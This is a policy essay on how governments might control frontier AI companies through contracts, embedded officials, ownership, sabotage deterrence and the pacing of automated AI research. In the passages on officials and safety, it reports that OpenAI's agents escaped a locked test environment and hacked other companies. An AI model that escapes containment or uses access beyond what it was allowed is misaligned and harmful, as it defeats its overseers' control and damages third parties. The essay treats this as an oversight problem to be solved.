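A government may not need much control over AI companies if they are happy to sell to it. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) reports a survey of and interviews with business leaders at AI firms. They regarded the US Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, which Bowne calls one of the main obstacles. They preferred quick, flexible agreements to fixed requirements. On this evidence, a defence ministry that wanted more research from AI companies could start by offering them such agreements.

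Some companies will still refuse some kinds of work, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist military pressure. But both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. One company's refusal matters little when a competitor has a model nearly as good. If one company were years ahead, its refusal would matter much more, and a government might well compel it to cooperate.

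#### Officials inside the company

Under a contract, the government gets answers to its own questions but doesn't learn what the company has discovered for itself. Fist and colleagues propose placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside the leading companies, where they could follow major research projects and models that the public can't use. The proposal would give the centre at least $84 million a year.

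Placing government officials inside AI companies would help with a gap in the current laws. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Fist and colleagues, neither California's AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose this. An official working on site might have learned of it anyway.

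Officials who can observe a company's research can't necessarily stop it. A few dozen of them couldn't read a thousand results a day, so they would depend on the company's own AI to find the important ones. The officials would be another possible source of leaks.

#### What ownership would add

In a joint project, several companies could combine their chips. Merging three equal companies would triple the computing power available to each, which by the same rough formula equals about five months of progress. But the country would lose the competition between the companies and, if all three had been trying different approaches, some protection against choosing the wrong one.

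Ownership would let a government replace the managers, set every research priority and continue work that made no money. The government could do much of this without owning the company, through contracts and legal orders, though hostile managers might comply slowly or badly. Even as owner, it couldn't force researchers to stay, and as long as people still choose the problems and judge the results, it could lose more from their departure than it gained by taking the chips.

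A better argument for state ownership is that a private company could become too powerful. Fist and colleagues worry that automated AI R&D could widen the gap between a company's internal models and everyone else's. As an example, they cite the Dutch East India Company, which gained a monopoly on nutmeg in the seventeenth century by killing, enslaving or expelling most people in the Banda Islands. But a government that took over an AI company would combine the company's models with an army and a police force, which could make any abuse harder to stop.

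None of the 23 proposals involves state ownership. They are supposed to cost little if the dangers never appear and to avoid creating powers that someone is likely to misuse, and a state takeover would have trouble meeting either condition. One think tank's omission of ownership doesn't prove that it is unnecessary. Still, with leads of months and several companies competing, premises 1 to 4 support posting guards, requiring some licences and giving officials access to the centre much more strongly than taking it over.

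### Slowing down at home

Even limited closure can slow a country's own research, as nuclear secrecy did. Suppose secrecy adds eight months to a country's lead over its rival but slows the country's research by a quarter, so that it makes nine months of progress a year. If the rival keeps making twelve, the added lead disappears after two years and eight months.

The rival might not keep up that pace, though, if it had been relying on the leader's discoveries. ChinaTalk discusses what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. Limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to do AI research, would probably reduce the American lead but not eliminate it.

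Delaying the release of new models might reduce the American lead even less. If Chinese developers gain about six months by following American companies, holding back each American model for another six months would leave them with six months less of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models in each country might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China.

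That conclusion depends on weak estimates of how much China gains by following. It is also only about the lead and leaves out the benefits of AI at home. Even if the United States kept its whole lead, American hospitals and battery makers would have to wait the extra six months for advances such as new medicines.

### The threat of sabotage

A rival may act against a closed research centre before seeing what it produces. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They reason that one country's attempt to build superintelligence endangers the others whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. The others therefore have reason to threaten sabotage, and no country will make the attempt if they all believe the threats. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea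 that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

Rival states might end up sabotaging each other's AI projects even if no government adopted this as policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls it a possible default. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or tampering with a model and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. Precedents include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War. Such an arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and was able to sabotage it.

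Observing a rival's AI progress may be the hardest part of deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the three authors admit. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this, because even with access to the company's data and staff, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service might steal documents that METR never saw, but it would also have to work out whether they were accurate.

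States could also lose the ability to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attacks as a last resort, after hacking and other covert methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Security requirements are otherwise the easiest controls to justify, but they could weaken deterrence based on sabotage by making projects harder to attack.

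Critics also question whether the threats are legitimate. In their RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rivals are defending themselves. That is reasonable if the country really is seeking dominance, but a rival that mistook a battery project for a weapons project would also think it was acting in self-defence.

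Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts the proposal would succeed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience.

The danger of sabotage gives a government one more reason to help protect AI companies, since few companies can defend themselves against a foreign state. It is also a reason not to take them over. A rival would find it harder to believe that a government-run centre was working only on batteries, and a takeover might concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to attack. Secrecy could increase the danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got.

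Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, suggest a form of control between regulation and ownership. They want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government business or avoid losing access to large markets. The idea could work for drone software, but it would be much harder to apply to a general research model unless governments moved their military research to separate centres and gave up some of the savings from sharing.

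### Control for the sake of safety

A government could also control AI research for reasons other than beating a rival. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that this might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask it to slow anything down yet.

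thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count from the day of publication, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. OpenAI's security breach had shaken even Sam Altman, who said on a podcast, as Axios reports, that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

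The signatories didn't agree about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the new powers wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. From outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the statement was too soft, and doubted that security measures or oversight could contain an AI system once it was seriously improving itself.

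Fist and colleagues, who wrote their proposals in response to the statement, note that it gives no specific evidence for its claims. They find some support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI R&D. The arguments that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is the right answer, are more qualitative. METR's assessment of Anthropic three months later made the concern about speed more credible but didn't show that pacing would work.

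They also define "pacing" more exactly. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI R&D were too risky and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or into making existing AI more widely useful. A battery maker, for example, might then get more computing time. A government that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to want this, because the restricted work could be what was extending its lead.

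A government's policies can show whether it wants an advantage or fears losing control. If it wants an advantage, it will let its own companies automate AI R&D as fast as they can and will try to keep foreigners out. If it fears losing control, it will limit dangerous work no matter who does it, and will want its rivals to have good safety methods too.

Governments may want both. Seven of the 23 proposals would extend the American lead, and another calls for joint safety guidelines with China. Fist and colleagues see no contradiction, because a country that is further ahead can be more careful. So the presence of officials inside an AI company would not be good evidence for Conclusion B until we knew what they were there to do.

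Safety isn't a reason for state ownership either. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment wouldn't have been easier to contain if the government had owned the company. Fist and colleagues think testing such models in a much more secure data centre would reduce the risk, and a private company could build that data centre.
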